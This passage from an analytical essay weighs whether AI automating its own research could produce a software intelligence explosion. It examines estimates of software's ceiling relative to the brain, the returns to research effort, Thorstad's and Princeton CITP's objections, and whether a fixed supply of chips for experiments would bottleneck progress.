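| 10^29 (February 2025 assumption) | 5 | 9 to 17 | 13 |
| 10^28 (August 2025 assumption) | 2 to 6 | 6 to 16 | 11 |
| 1.4 × 10^27 (GPT-6 Astra, estimated) | about 1 to 5 | about 5 to 15 | 10 |
| 10^26 (most Claude models of 2026, at most) | 0 to 4 | 4 to 14 | 9 |

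GPT-6 Astra can't yet fully automate AI research, so the right row depends on which model first can. Nesov expects the largest runs to reach 2 × 10^28 operations in 2028 and 2.2 × 10^29 in 2031. If full automation arrives in 2028 with one of those models, the August assumption will have been about right. If it arrives sooner, or with a smaller model, AI will have reached that level with fewer operations than Davidson and Houlden expected, so part of the room for better algorithms will already have been used up.

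### Testing the estimate

The estimate of 10^15 operations per second for the brain could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Hutter cites estimates from 10^15 to 10^16. Some come from counting neurons and synapses, others from extrapolating simulations of small parts of the brain or from comparing speech-recognition software with the part of the brain that processes sound. At 10^16, a lifetime of learning takes 10^25 operations, and every total in the table falls by one OOM.

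The 10^24 leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that produced the newborn's brain. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* counts only the final training run, not the experiments that led to it. These omissions are roughly parallel, and the genome is too small to pass on much detailed knowledge. But it could still pass on a very good starting point for learning, which AI researchers would have to discover for themselves.

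Multiplying the seven factors is harder to defend, because it treats them as independent, and they may not be. Sparse models, for example, need more data to deliver their full benefit, and the threefold gain requires three times as much per active parameter. Nesov expects the largest models of 2028 to have less than a quarter of the data they would ideally use, and he is unsure how much of the benefit from sparsity would survive. The gain from a better algorithm can therefore depend on having more data. Data quality and relevance may also overlap, since well-chosen data is both good and relevant.

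Adding all the low figures and all the high ones also gives a misleading range. The total reaches 14 OOMs only if every gain is at the top of its range. If each gain were equally likely to fall anywhere in its range (on a logarithmic scale) and the errors were independent, there would be a 90% chance that the total was between about 7 and 11 OOMs, with a midpoint of 9. Davidson and Houlden's cut lowers the midpoint to 7. But the errors probably aren't independent, because the same people made all the guesses in the same way. If they were too optimistic about one row, they may have been too optimistic about the rest.

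Davidson and Houlden themselves raise a further doubt, because the gains they estimate are much larger than any that researchers have measured in AI software. Epoch AI found that the compute needed to match GPT-2 fell by about 2 OOMs in three years, and found no much larger gain over any period. That record measures the fall in the compute needed for a fixed ability, but the relevant measure here is how much better a system a company can train with a fixed amount of compute. The two measures are equal if each improvement multiplies the value of compute by the same factor in training runs of every size, but some improvements help more in larger runs.

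Davidson and Houlden apply their OOMs only to doing more with the same compute. They expect much less room for doing the same with less, since some amount of computation must be too little to learn the job at all. The calculation about the undertrained brain shows how large the difference can be. If better use of data saved 4.5 OOMs, a learner as good as a human would need only about 3 × 10^19 operations. That is about a thirtieth of what GPT-2 took, going by Transformer's comparison of its training run with larger ones, and it is hard to believe that anyone could train a human-level researcher with so little. The historical record is therefore weak evidence against Davidson and Houlden's range, but nobody seems to have measured the kind of gains it describes.

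### Is the range too narrow?

Readers mostly objected that the upper end of the estimate was too low. One asked why better learning rules should give a gain of 3 to 30 times when known physical limits would allow 300 or 3 million. The same reader saw no reason to stop at 300 for better data. Davidson replied that the entry for learning rules covered all the improvements nobody had thought of, and was the least grounded number in the list. He had asked people with relevant expertise to guess the size of each gain, then had others review the guesses. He agreed that the true uncertainty was much wider than the range in the simulations, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

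It isn't clear that better learning rules have an upper limit in the sense the estimate requires. Davidson and Houlden mention that, in the extreme, AI could write knowledge directly into a program instead of having the program learn it. Such a program would need hardly any training, so its training efficiency would be almost unlimited. But the AI would still have to find out what to write, and the estimate doesn't account for that work.

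Another reader thought 14 OOMs was not so extreme for the limits of any technology, noting that the cost of a transistor fell by about 8 OOMs between 1969 and 2005. Davidson answered that transistors began far below the standard evolution had set, while most of the disputed software gains would be above it. He suggested energy use as a better comparison. At 10^15 operations per second and 20 watts, a brain performs about 5 × 10^13 operations per joule. Landauer's limit allows about 3 × 10^19, so conventional computing could beat the brain by roughly 6 OOMs. That is close to the 7 OOMs in the middle of his range for software, but it is only an analogy, since a limit on energy implies nothing about how well a program can learn.

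The bottom of the range is as doubtful as the top. Every row of the list has a minimum gain of at least 3x, but it would not be very surprising if one or two of them gave no benefit on real chips. If only the first row held up, at its minimum, the ceiling would be one OOM above the brain.

With 10^28 operations of compute, catching up with human learning would supply 4 OOMs. That is more than the 3 needed for dramatic progress, even without relying on guesses about gains beyond human learning. It would supply 3.1 OOMs with GPT-6's estimated compute, which is barely enough, and only 2 with 10^26 operations. Getting ten years of progress in one year does depend on those guesses. When Davidson raised the upper end of the range for gains beyond the brain from 10 OOMs to 16, the simulated chance of at least three years of progress in one hardly changed, but the chance of at least ten rose by about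 ten percentage points.

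## Does research get harder faster than AI researchers improve?

Software progress could stall many orders of magnitude below its ceiling because each improvement takes more work to find than the one before. Whether it does depends on r, the returns to research effort. Most published estimates put r somewhat above 1, which would mean progress accelerates. But these estimates come from years when AI companies' computing power was growing very fast, and adjusting them for a fixed stock of chips takes a lot of judgement.

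### Ideas get harder to find

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, compared the pace of progress in several fields with the research that went into it. According to Chan and colleagues' summary, it found that computer hardware, farming and drug development needed more and more research labour to keep up the same rate of progress. The best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of chip capacity about every two years. Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) cites the paper's finding that the productivity of chip research fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Chipmakers kept the law going only by putting in about 18 times as much effort.

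Thorstad, a philosopher, takes his figures for farming and medicine from other studies. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60% after inflation, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%, so each dollar bought roughly half as much growth. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Stricter rules and costlier trials probably explain part of that fall.

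None of this puts r below 1 by itself. Over the 43 years of the chip data, capacity doubled about 21 times while effort doubled a little over four times, which makes r about 5. Forethought gets 5 to 7 for hardware from the price of computing. So the textbook case of ideas getting harder to find is also a case where returns were far above the threshold. (Both figures include spending on equipment, so they overstate r for thinking alone.)

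Returns to research are much lower in the economy as a whole than in chips. According to Chan and colleagues, the number of American researchers grew 100-fold over seven decades, or 6.8% a year. Income per person has grown by roughly 2% a year, so r is only about 0.3. A software loop with returns like those of the whole economy would slow down from the start, while one with returns like those of chips would explode. Both outcomes are consistent with the general rule that ideas get harder to find, so researchers have tried to measure r for software directly.

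### Setting gains against effort

The basic method for estimating r is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. In Forethought's crudest example, the typical family of algorithms became 28% more efficient per year on large problems. Its proxies for research effort, American programming jobs and computer science degrees, grew 12- to 25-fold between 1970 and 2014, or about 7% a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of 4. Forethought warns against trusting this number much, and rightly, since most programmers never work on improving algorithms.

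Epoch AI made a more careful estimate for computer vision, where training efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. It measured research effort by the number of researchers in the field and estimated r at 1.4, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields were 1.6 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), 1.1 for linear programming, 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems and 0.8 for computer chess.

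Ho and Whitfill extended this work in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), which covers computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Chan and colleagues report the paper's central values as 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so only one of the three lies wholly above 1. The second interval is so wide that it is nearly useless. Each doubling of software takes 6.2 times as much effort as the last at the low end of that interval, and 1.3 times as much at the high end.

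They measure effort by counting the different people who published papers in a field. Only the growth rate of this count enters the calculation, so an undercount matters only if the number of missing people grows faster or slower than the number counted. For example, a count of language researchers omits people in computer vision, whose work contributed a good deal to language models. A broader count would include many people whose work had no effect on language models. Researchers at companies that stop publishing also disappear from the data. If efficiency triples every year while the number of authors doubles, the estimate of r is 1.6. But if the true effort also tripled, r would be 1, which would not support the case for acceleration.

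The measure of progress is no more reliable. Epoch AI collected estimates of how fast the training compute needed for a given capability has been falling, and found a range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year once error bars were included. Much of the work on r assumes a threefold fall each year. The best estimate in Epoch AI's post is now tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. Tenfold is about twice as fast as threefold on a logarithmic scale, so r for language models would roughly double, unless the faster pace is recent and doesn't apply to the years used to estimate r.

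Averaged over the three fields, Ho and Whitfill's fitted exponents are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. This λ is oddly high. Taken literally, it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, when one would expect the speed to less than double because people duplicate some of each other's work. The data constrain the ratio of the two exponents better than either one alone, so we can judge whether progress accelerates but not how quickly. Chan and colleagues' estimate that progress would be ten times as fast after 17 months uses the difference between the exponents, 0.39. With the same ratio and a λ of 0.6, the value Forethought assumes, the difference is 0.17 and the tenfold speed-up takes about three years.

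### From 1.4 up to 4 and down to 1.2

Historical values of r come from human researchers whose supply of chips kept growing. In Forethought's August 2025 estimate, Davidson and Houlden try to convert the value for computer vision into one for AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips.

| What the step corrects for | Change | r afterwards | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Starting point: computer vision) | | 1.4 | Data on researchers and efficiency |
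| Better training makes AI more capable as well as cheaper | × 2 | 2.8 | Toy experiments and studies of human productivity |
| Improvements made after the main training run | × 1.45 | 4 | Judgement |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 | Judgement |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware to design for | × 9/16 | 1.7 | Comparison of two studies |
| Researchers find the easier improvements before full automation | − 0.5 | 1.2 | A guess about the ceiling |

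The first correction has the largest effect. If a company doubles its training efficiency, it can train a model with twice the effective compute, and that model may be more useful than twice as many copies of the old one. Toy machine-learning experiments suggest that it is equivalent to about 1.7 doublings of the workforce, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. Davidson and Houlden use 2, although they say they trust the experiments more. With 1.7, the final estimate after all the corrections would be 1.0, which implies steady exponential progress, and with 2.5 it would be 1.5, which implies acceleration. Whether the estimate implies acceleration therefore depends on how one averages two weak pieces of evidence.

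The sizes of the next two corrections, for post-training gains and for experiments, are not based on measurements. People disagree widely about how much a shortage of experiments would hurt, and a cut of a quarter is among the milder estimates.

The factor of 9/16 comes from two estimates of how quickly the compute needed to reach a fixed level of image recognition fell. OpenAI found that it halved every 16 months, while Epoch AI's method gave nine months. Davidson and Houlden attribute the difference to algorithms that only help on larger hardware, but the two studies also covered different periods and used different methods. Davidson and Houlden admit that OpenAI's figure doesn't strictly measure progress on fixed hardware, because reaching a fixed level of performance takes less and less hardware over time. They think progress on a constant amount of hardware might be slightly faster.

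The last correction assumes that r falls steadily to 0 as software approaches its ceiling. It also assumes that the ceiling is about 10 orders of magnitude away and that software will cover about three of those by 2030, which reduces r by three tenths, from 1.7 to about 1.2.

Davidson and Houlden's final range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, which gives a 58% chance that r is above 1 when AI takes over the research. As a check, they also estimate r from running costs alone, leaving out any gain in capability. This gives 1 to 2, and they conclude that r probably exceeds 1 even on this narrower measure. But this estimate leaves out the three downward corrections in the table, which would lower it to about 0.3 to 0.6 if applied at the same size. On these numbers, cheaper copies of the same AI researcher would not be enough to sustain an explosion, and AI researchers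 would also have to become better at research.

### Did software improve because computers grew?

The most serious threat to all these estimates is that software improved while compute was also growing. If compute growth caused part of the measured software gain, that part would disappear once compute stopped growing, and no number of AI researchers working in the same way would bring it back.

Some algorithmic improvements increase efficiency more in large training runs than in small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with an older type called the LSTM. In training runs of about 10^15 operations, a modern transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an LSTM to do equally well. At 3 × 10^16 operations, it needed 26 times less. When they extrapolated to 10^23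 operations, the combined gain from all the innovations they studied exceeded 20,000-fold. Nearly all of that gain comes from the move to transformers and the adoption of the Chinchilla scaling laws.

Between the two measured points, the transformer's advantage grows about 2.6-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. Training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year, so the advantage would have grown roughly 1.8- to 2-fold a year without any new ideas. On a logarithmic scale, that is more than half of the threefold annual gain that many estimates of r assume. Subtracting it lowers Ho and Whitfill's highest central value for r from 1.9 to roughly between 0.7 and 0.9.

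This cut is probably too large for the estimates that already correct for scale. Davidson and Houlden's factor of 9/16 is meant to remove the same effect, and replacing it with the larger cut would lower their estimate only from 1.2 to between 0.8 and 1.0. The evidence for the cut is also limited. Gundlach and colleagues could afford only small experiments, none above 10^18 operations, so the figure of 20,000 comes from extending their curves by five orders of magnitude. They didn't test improvements in data themselves, and they left out post-training.

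Better data may account for most of the software progress. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later, have fairly similar designs. If software had improved tenfold a year, the total gain between them would be about a factor of a million, which is hard to attribute to the changes in architecture. Over the same years, companies moved from training on raw web pages to training on heavily filtered text, much of it written by other models. Epoch AI also points out that capabilities had kept improving over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does.

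If data drove most of the gains, fixed chips are less of a problem, since AI researchers could go on making better data. But one of the most effective techniques, distillation, trains a small model on the outputs of a large "teacher" model, which has to be trained first. DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. Distillation therefore reduces the compute needed for existing abilities without extending what the largest model can do. A company with fixed chips could run more copies, but distillation wouldn't directly make them better.

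Faster measured progress raises r, while dependence on scale lowers it. After weighing both effects, the Epoch AI author thought an explosion was less likely than they had before, but didn't rule it out. AI researchers might find algorithms that work much better at the scale they already have. The author suspects such algorithms are hard to find, because otherwise human researchers would have found more of them.

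### Why the true value may be higher

Most estimates of r leave out improvements made after the main training run, as Chan and colleagues note. One such improvement, like letting a model use tools or giving it a better way to search for answers, has typically raised performance as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. For early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the gain was about tenfold on some science and mathematics tests. These gains multiply those from better training. But nobody has good data on how quickly they arrive, because companies don't publish what they spend on post-training. Davidson and Houlden, who raised r by only 45% to account for these gains, worry that returns may fall steeply once researchers have gotten what they can out of a given base model.

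The other reason is that AI researchers could improve in ways other than growing in number. Speed is the easiest of these to quantify. In Forethought's model, running 30 times as many AI researchers makes software progress 2.8 times as fast, while making each of them think 30 times as fast makes it 5.5 times as fast, because extra researchers get in each other's way and faster ones don't. Software gains therefore speed up progress more when they are used to make researchers think faster than when they are used to run more copies.

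Quality could matter even more. If, as Chan and colleagues suggest, many mediocre researchers can't replace one genius, r is higher than the standard calculation implies, perhaps much higher. But r could also be lower, because making a system smarter may take far more research than making it more efficient. Existing estimates measure efficiency because there is no agreed unit for intelligence.

### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

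Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI will reach human level, and he accepts that progress may be quick for a while, but he doubts that it could keep accelerating through many rounds of improvement. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the first fish caught are near the surface and easily fooled, and later ones are deep and wary. Better anglers help, but the remaining fish are still harder to catch, and AI researchers would likewise face harder problems as research advanced. Even a mild decline in returns becomes large when it compounds over many rounds.

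He also warns against assuming that a steep curve will continue. In 1960, a well-known model fitted to past growth predicted that world population would become infinite by 2026, but it is now a little over eight billion.

The argument from compounding works only if r is below 1 most of the way. Suppose r is 0.8, λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a month. Each doubling then takes 19% longer than the last, and ten of them take about two years. The first year brings just under seven doublings, equal to about two years of progress at the 2020 to 2024 pace, which falls short of the three-year standard for dramatic progress. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last.

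So Thorstad's general point about falling returns doesn't settle the matter, and he would need evidence that software is more like the whole economy than like chips. It is still fair for him to ask the other side for evidence. The arguments he examines, by the philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, date from 2010 and 2014 and contain little measurement. Chalmers points to the gap between Alan Turing's inventions and an average person's, and infers that small gains in ability bring large gains in the machines people design. Thorstad replies that this is a single data point from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made.

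The estimates of r are the kind of evidence he asks for, but a weaker form of his reply applies to them too, because they cover a decade or so of progress, all of it below the level at which the loop would start. Forethought answers that humans are presumably just the first animals clever enough to do science, so there is no particular reason for returns to collapse a little above human level. That seems right, but it concerns where the ceiling is, and r could fall below 1 long before software reached it.

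Thorstad is also arguing against a stronger claim than that AI progress will be dramatic. Many of the people he criticises expect machines hundreds or thousands of times as intelligent as a human, though it is unclear exactly what that means. Three orders of magnitude of effective compute is a much lower bar, and a feedback loop could reach it before slowing down as he predicts.

### What if growth follows the logarithm of intelligence?

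In a post from January 2018, Princeton CITP, the university's centre for information technology policy, proposed a much steeper form of diminishing returns. Its example is computer chess. Over more than 30 years, hardware and chess algorithms both improved exponentially, yet the strength of the best programs, measured in Elo points, rose in almost a straight line. If designing machines is like playing chess, then the speed of progress depends only on the logarithm of the designer's intelligence I:

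dI/dt = c·log I

Intelligence at time T then grows roughly as T·log T, which is only slightly faster than linear growth. If intelligence starts at 1,000, a machine ten times as intelligent makes progress only a third faster in absolute terms, and its percentage growth rate is 87% lower. The standard equation gives the same result when the exponent on software quality is about 0.14, whereas steady exponential growth requires an exponent of 1.

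Thorstad makes a similar argument with more cases. Exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and few people would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

The weak point is the choice of scale. A lead of 100 Elo points always means an expected score of 64%, or odds of about 1.8 to 1, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds by the same factor. Linear growth in Elo is therefore exponential growth in the odds of winning. Both scales are valid, but neither measures how much research a machine can do, which is what feeds back into the loop. The equation has the same problem, since log I changes with the unit of intelligence and the post doesn't specify one.

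People who argue that a software intelligence explosion is possible measure software in units of research labour rather than intelligence. Growth measured this way would stay nearly linear only if doubling the workforce barely sped up research, or if ideas got harder to find far faster than the software data suggest.

Princeton CITP found strong diminishing returns very plausible on the basis of complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, but added "We can't know for sure." It was disputing Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and its argument does show that an explosion isn't certain. The argument is weaker as a forecast, even for chess. Epoch AI's r of 0.8 for chess programs corresponds to an exponent of 0.75 if λ is 1. The growth rate of a loop with those returns would gradually fall, but its growth would be much closer to exponential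 than to linear.

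## Would a fixed supply of chips for experiments hold research back?

AI researchers rarely know whether an idea works until they test it on chips. A company with far more researchers and no more chips could soon have more ideas than it can test. How much this slows the loop depends mostly on whether experiments need less compute as software improves. If they do, a fixed stock of chips is a fairly mild handicap. If they don't, it could prevent dramatic progress even with r well above 1.

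### Why ideas have to run on chips

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) describes a typical month at an AI company. One big training run takes most of the compute, and several teams share the rest. Each team does about one small training run a week, with even smaller runs in between to find bugs. Ideas that do well are tested at larger scale, and the best eventually go into the big run. The chips are rarely idle, because one team's experiments run while another team writes code.

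If AI made coding 100 times as fast, researchers would still have to wait for experiments, interpret the results and decide what to try next. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that software would improve only about five times as fast. For AI that matches the best human researchers in every part of the job, with 30 times as many copies each working 30 times as fast, they guess that software would improve 25 times as fast. Both guesses are based largely on judgement, though the second also draws on surveys of AI researchers.

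The AI researchers also need chips to run on, and those chips can't be used for experiments at the same time. How a company would best divide its chips between the two uses is an open question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which models how AI takes over research tasks, leaves it to later work.

### A thousand times more researchers

Economists have a standard formula for combining two inputs that can partly replace each other. Applied to AI research, it is

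F = [γ·K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)·L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is research effort, which replaces E in the standard equation. K is compute for experiments, L is the labour of human and AI researchers, and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labour can replace compute. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ · L^(1−γ).

Suppose the two weights are equal, K stays at 1 and L rises from 1 to 1,000. At σ = 1, research effort rises by the square root of 1,000, about 32-fold. At σ = 0.5, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is −1, so F = 1/(0.5 + 0.5/1,000) = 1.998. Research effort doesn't quite double, and it wouldn't even with a billion times more researchers. At σ = 2, effort rises 266-fold.

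The table shows what happens between 0.5 and 1. The last column assumes that software efficiency was tripling every year before AI took over the research, that AI started with 1,000 times the labour of the human staff, and that this labour then grew in proportion to software efficiency. It also sets r at 1.2 and λ at 1.

| σ | Pace of progress with 1,000 times the researchers | Highest possible pace | Software gain in the first year |
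|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32× | no limit | about 2,000-fold |
| 0.91 | 18× | 1,024× | about 90-fold |
| 0.83 | 10× | 32× | about 25-fold |
| 0.71 | 4.9× | 5.7× | about 8-fold |
| 0.5 | 2.0× | 2× | about 3.5-fold |

Only the top row passes the 1,000-fold mark for dramatic progress, even though progress in that row slows from the first day. So a big enough jump in the workforce can produce a year of dramatic progress without any acceleration.

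Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the conditions for progress to keep accelerating on fixed chips. If σ is above 1, r must be above 1, as in the standard equation. If σ is exactly 1, r must be above 1/(1−γ), which is 2 with equal weights. If σ is below 1, β must be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. If β were negative, a fixed number of human researchers could produce an explosion by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

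These conditions apply to the long run, and a loop that eventually fails them might still produce a lot of progress first. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, argues that σ most likely lies between 0.83 and 1, and that the exact value in that range makes little difference until research labour has grown about 100,000-fold. The value seems to matter sooner than that. At σ = 0.83, once labour has grown 1,000-fold, doubling it again adds only about 15% to the pace, so r would have to be above 5 for progress to accelerate. With r at 3, the first year would bring a roughly 400-fold gain, still short of the mark.

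### Borrowing σ from factories

Epoch AI researchers who raised this objection took their σ of 0.7 from a study of the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing. If AI research were similar, progress could never be more than five or six times as fast as it is today. That would narrowly rule out the dramatic year, which requires software to improve six or seven times as fast as it did between 2020 and 2024. Other economic estimates of σ, converted from Forethought's figures, range from about 0.45 to 0.87.

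Forethought gives several reasons not to apply these estimates to a software explosion. The ratio of labour to capital typically varied about twofold in the studies, whereas a software explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. The studies also look at short periods, and σ seems to be closer to 1 over decades. This is perhaps because firms find new ways of working that suit the inputs they have plenty of, and fast-thinking AI could make such changes in days or weeks. AI companies can also get more out of their chips by testing ideas on tiny models first, an option with no equivalent in a washing-machine factory.

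The studies also measure only the effect of more workers, not better ones. In a survey that Forethought cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. The median guess was six times, though eight guesses are weak evidence. If six is roughly right, a ceiling of five or six is too low, because a company would reach it with human talent alone.

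### What four companies' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ for AI research directly. Chips have become much cheaper relative to staff, so a company trying to get the most research for its money should have bought more compute per researcher. The size of that shift indicates σ. If the price of labour relative to compute doubles, σ is 1 if compute per researcher also doubles, and above 1 if it more than doubles.

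Their 27 yearly observations cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2023. Headcounts come from a business database, wages from financial statements and job adverts, and compute prices from chip rental rates. No company publishes its research compute. Whitfill and Wu knew of one news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year.

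In the first version of the model, K is the amount of research compute, and the estimate of σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. As compute got cheaper, the companies bought so much more of it that wages became a smaller share of their research spending, as we would expect if compute and researchers were good substitutes.

In the second version, the useful input is the number of experiments close in size to the largest models, measured as research compute divided by training compute. Training runs grew so quickly that the price of each of these experiments rose faster than wages, even as chips got cheaper. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that staff couldn't replace experiments. Here the estimate of σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from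 0. A σ of 0 would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

So the same 27 observations imply either that chips are hardly a bottleneck or that they are an absolute one. The first version has better data behind it, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't change the estimate, and it changes it drastically.

The second version has a worse problem. It assumes that research compute is always a third of training compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in the data. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong. A σ of 0 would also be hard to reconcile with the companies' continued hiring, because with a constant number of experiments, new staff would have added nothing once there were enough people to run them. Neither version allows for researchers who are smarter or faster.

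### Do experiments have to grow with the largest models?

The disagreement is mainly about this question, and the answer matters more than the exact value of σ. Forethought points out that when software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Both inputs then grow with software, so the condition for acceleration is again that r exceeds 1, even if σ is low. In the example with σ at 0.83, software would then pass a 1,000-fold gain in just over four months, instead of reaching 25-fold in a year. Even with σ at 0.5, the first year's gain would rise from 3.5-fold to about 15-fold.

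This assumes that the compute needed for experiments falls as quickly as the compute needed for AI thinking. It may not, because most experiments involve training a model while most AI thinking involves running one, and an improvement can help one without helping the other. If σ is below 1, the slower of the two declines limits how quickly research speeds up.

A sceptic can also reply that researchers need to experiment on models close to the frontier, not old ones. A company that doubles its efficiency will probably use the gain to train a better model on the same chips. If a useful experiment needs 1% of the compute of the largest run, the company can run no more experiments than before. Forethought answers that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade. Yet progress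 in algorithms doesn't seem to have slowed. This is decent evidence against a strict bottleneck, although the number of researchers also rose, which may have partly made up for the drop in experiments.

Past research offers some evidence that small experiments can find major improvements. Researchers first developed the transformer, sparse models and a memory-saving technique called multi-query attention in training runs of around 10^19 operations or fewer. That is about an hour's work for one H100 chip, and roughly one ten-millionth of the compute used in a leading 2025 training run. The transformer's advantage grows with scale, but researchers could see it was better long before anyone trained a large one. Finding an improvement may therefore take very little compute, even if getting its full benefit takes a lot. However, these were some of the biggest single advances, which are presumably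 the easiest to spot. Smaller improvements could be much harder to distinguish from noise in a small test, even if many of them together add up to a large gain.

Davidson's critics moved him further in the optimistic direction. One noted that the compute available for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude since 2012, while the number of researchers had grown by only three or four. If σ were well below 1, either labour or compute should have become nearly worthless at some point, but companies still pay a lot for both. Davidson found this a convincing argument against a low σ for raw compute. He thought it was a weaker argument against a low σ for near-frontier experiments, since the number of those has changed much less.

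The critic then imagined a company with OpenAI's chips but a staff of aliens who think a tenth as fast, the best of them no better than OpenAI's median employee. This company would surely make much slower progress, perhaps ten times slower. The critic argued that it would be a strange coincidence if better researchers brought gains that large up to the level of OpenAI's present staff and then no more. Davidson called this probably the best argument against the near-frontier version, but didn't think it was fatal. He replied that the aliens would have more chips than they could use, while real researchers complain of having too few, so we may be near the point where a shortage of chips starts to limit progress. He didn't find this reply very plausible himself, because even slow researchers could set up an automated search and leave it running.

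### What researchers expect

Another way to estimate how much experiments matter is to ask researchers how much they would slow down with less compute. One estimate, based on guesses and informal polls, is that with a tenth of the compute they would work at 40% of their present pace. At σ = 1, this makes γ about 0.4. Kokotajlo and Lifland's surveys imply about 0.43.

Other methods give quite different weights. Ho and Whitfill infer γ from the share of research money spent on compute, which they put at about two thirds. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) fits a simple economic model to measures of AI research output and finds a weight of 0.8 on labour, leaving 0.2 for compute.

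| Weight on compute (γ) | Basis | r needed for acceleration at σ = 1 | Effect of 1,000 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | AI research output | 1.25 | 250× |
| 0.4 | Guesses and informal polls | 1.7 | 63× |
| 0.5 | Forethought's assumption | 2 | 32× |
| 0.67 | Share of research spending | 3 | 10× |

Ho and Whitfill's central values for r were 1.2 to 1.9. Most of that range is high enough for acceleration if the weight is 0.2, but only the top is high enough if the weight is 0.4. With a weight of two thirds, the whole range is far too low. Davidson and Houlden's correction for experiments lowered r by a quarter, which corresponds to a weight of 0.25, near the optimistic end. If they had used 0.4 and kept their other steps the same, their final estimate of r would have been just under 1 instead of 1.2.

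Answers about losing compute aren't enough to determine what happens when labour becomes abundant. The 40% figure is consistent with σ = 1, which puts no limit on the pace of progress. It is equally consistent with σ = 0.5 and a weight of one sixth on compute, in which case adding researchers could never make progress more than six times as fast.

Forethought asked AI researchers directly about abundant AI labour for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* Afterwards, it expected experiments to be a bottleneck, but thought AI could get significantly more out of the same chips, for example by designing experiments better or working on improvements that need little compute. The overall speed-up might be between 2 and 20 times. A dramatic year would need six or seven times, which falls inside that range, so the interviews don't settle the question either. After allowing for the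 bottleneck, Davidson put the chance of gaining at least five orders of magnitude in under a year, with no new hardware, at 10 to 40%, though this is a more demanding threshold than three years of progress in one.

### The supply of chips is still growing

No leading AI company has a fixed stock of chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, or about fourfold growth a year. Epoch AI expected roughly another fourfold increase for both OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026.

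Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's total computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, while its capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold. New chips have been especially good at running agents, partly because they have more and faster memory. If AI agents did the research, their number could therefore grow faster than the computing capacity available for their experiments. However, the 4.6-fold figure is a calculation of potential capacity. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on the findings, NVIDIA's GB300 reached only about half its calculated speed in a test with a real model.

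Steady growth in chips speeds up progress without changing the value of r at which the loop starts to accelerate by itself. The size of the speed-up depends on σ, which measures how easily labour can replace experiments. The following estimates assume that r is 1.2, compute grows fourfold a year, and research always gets the same share of it. If σ is below 1 and AI researchers are plentiful, research effort rises only in proportion to compute. Software growth then settles at about fivefold a year and effective compute growth at about 21-fold, or 1.3 years' worth of 2020 to 2024 progress each year. If σ is 1 and labour and compute have equal weights, effective compute grows about 250-fold a year, or 2.4 years' worth. If the weight on compute is 0.4 instead, it grows about 1,500-fold a year, which is dramatic progress without a software intelligence explosion.

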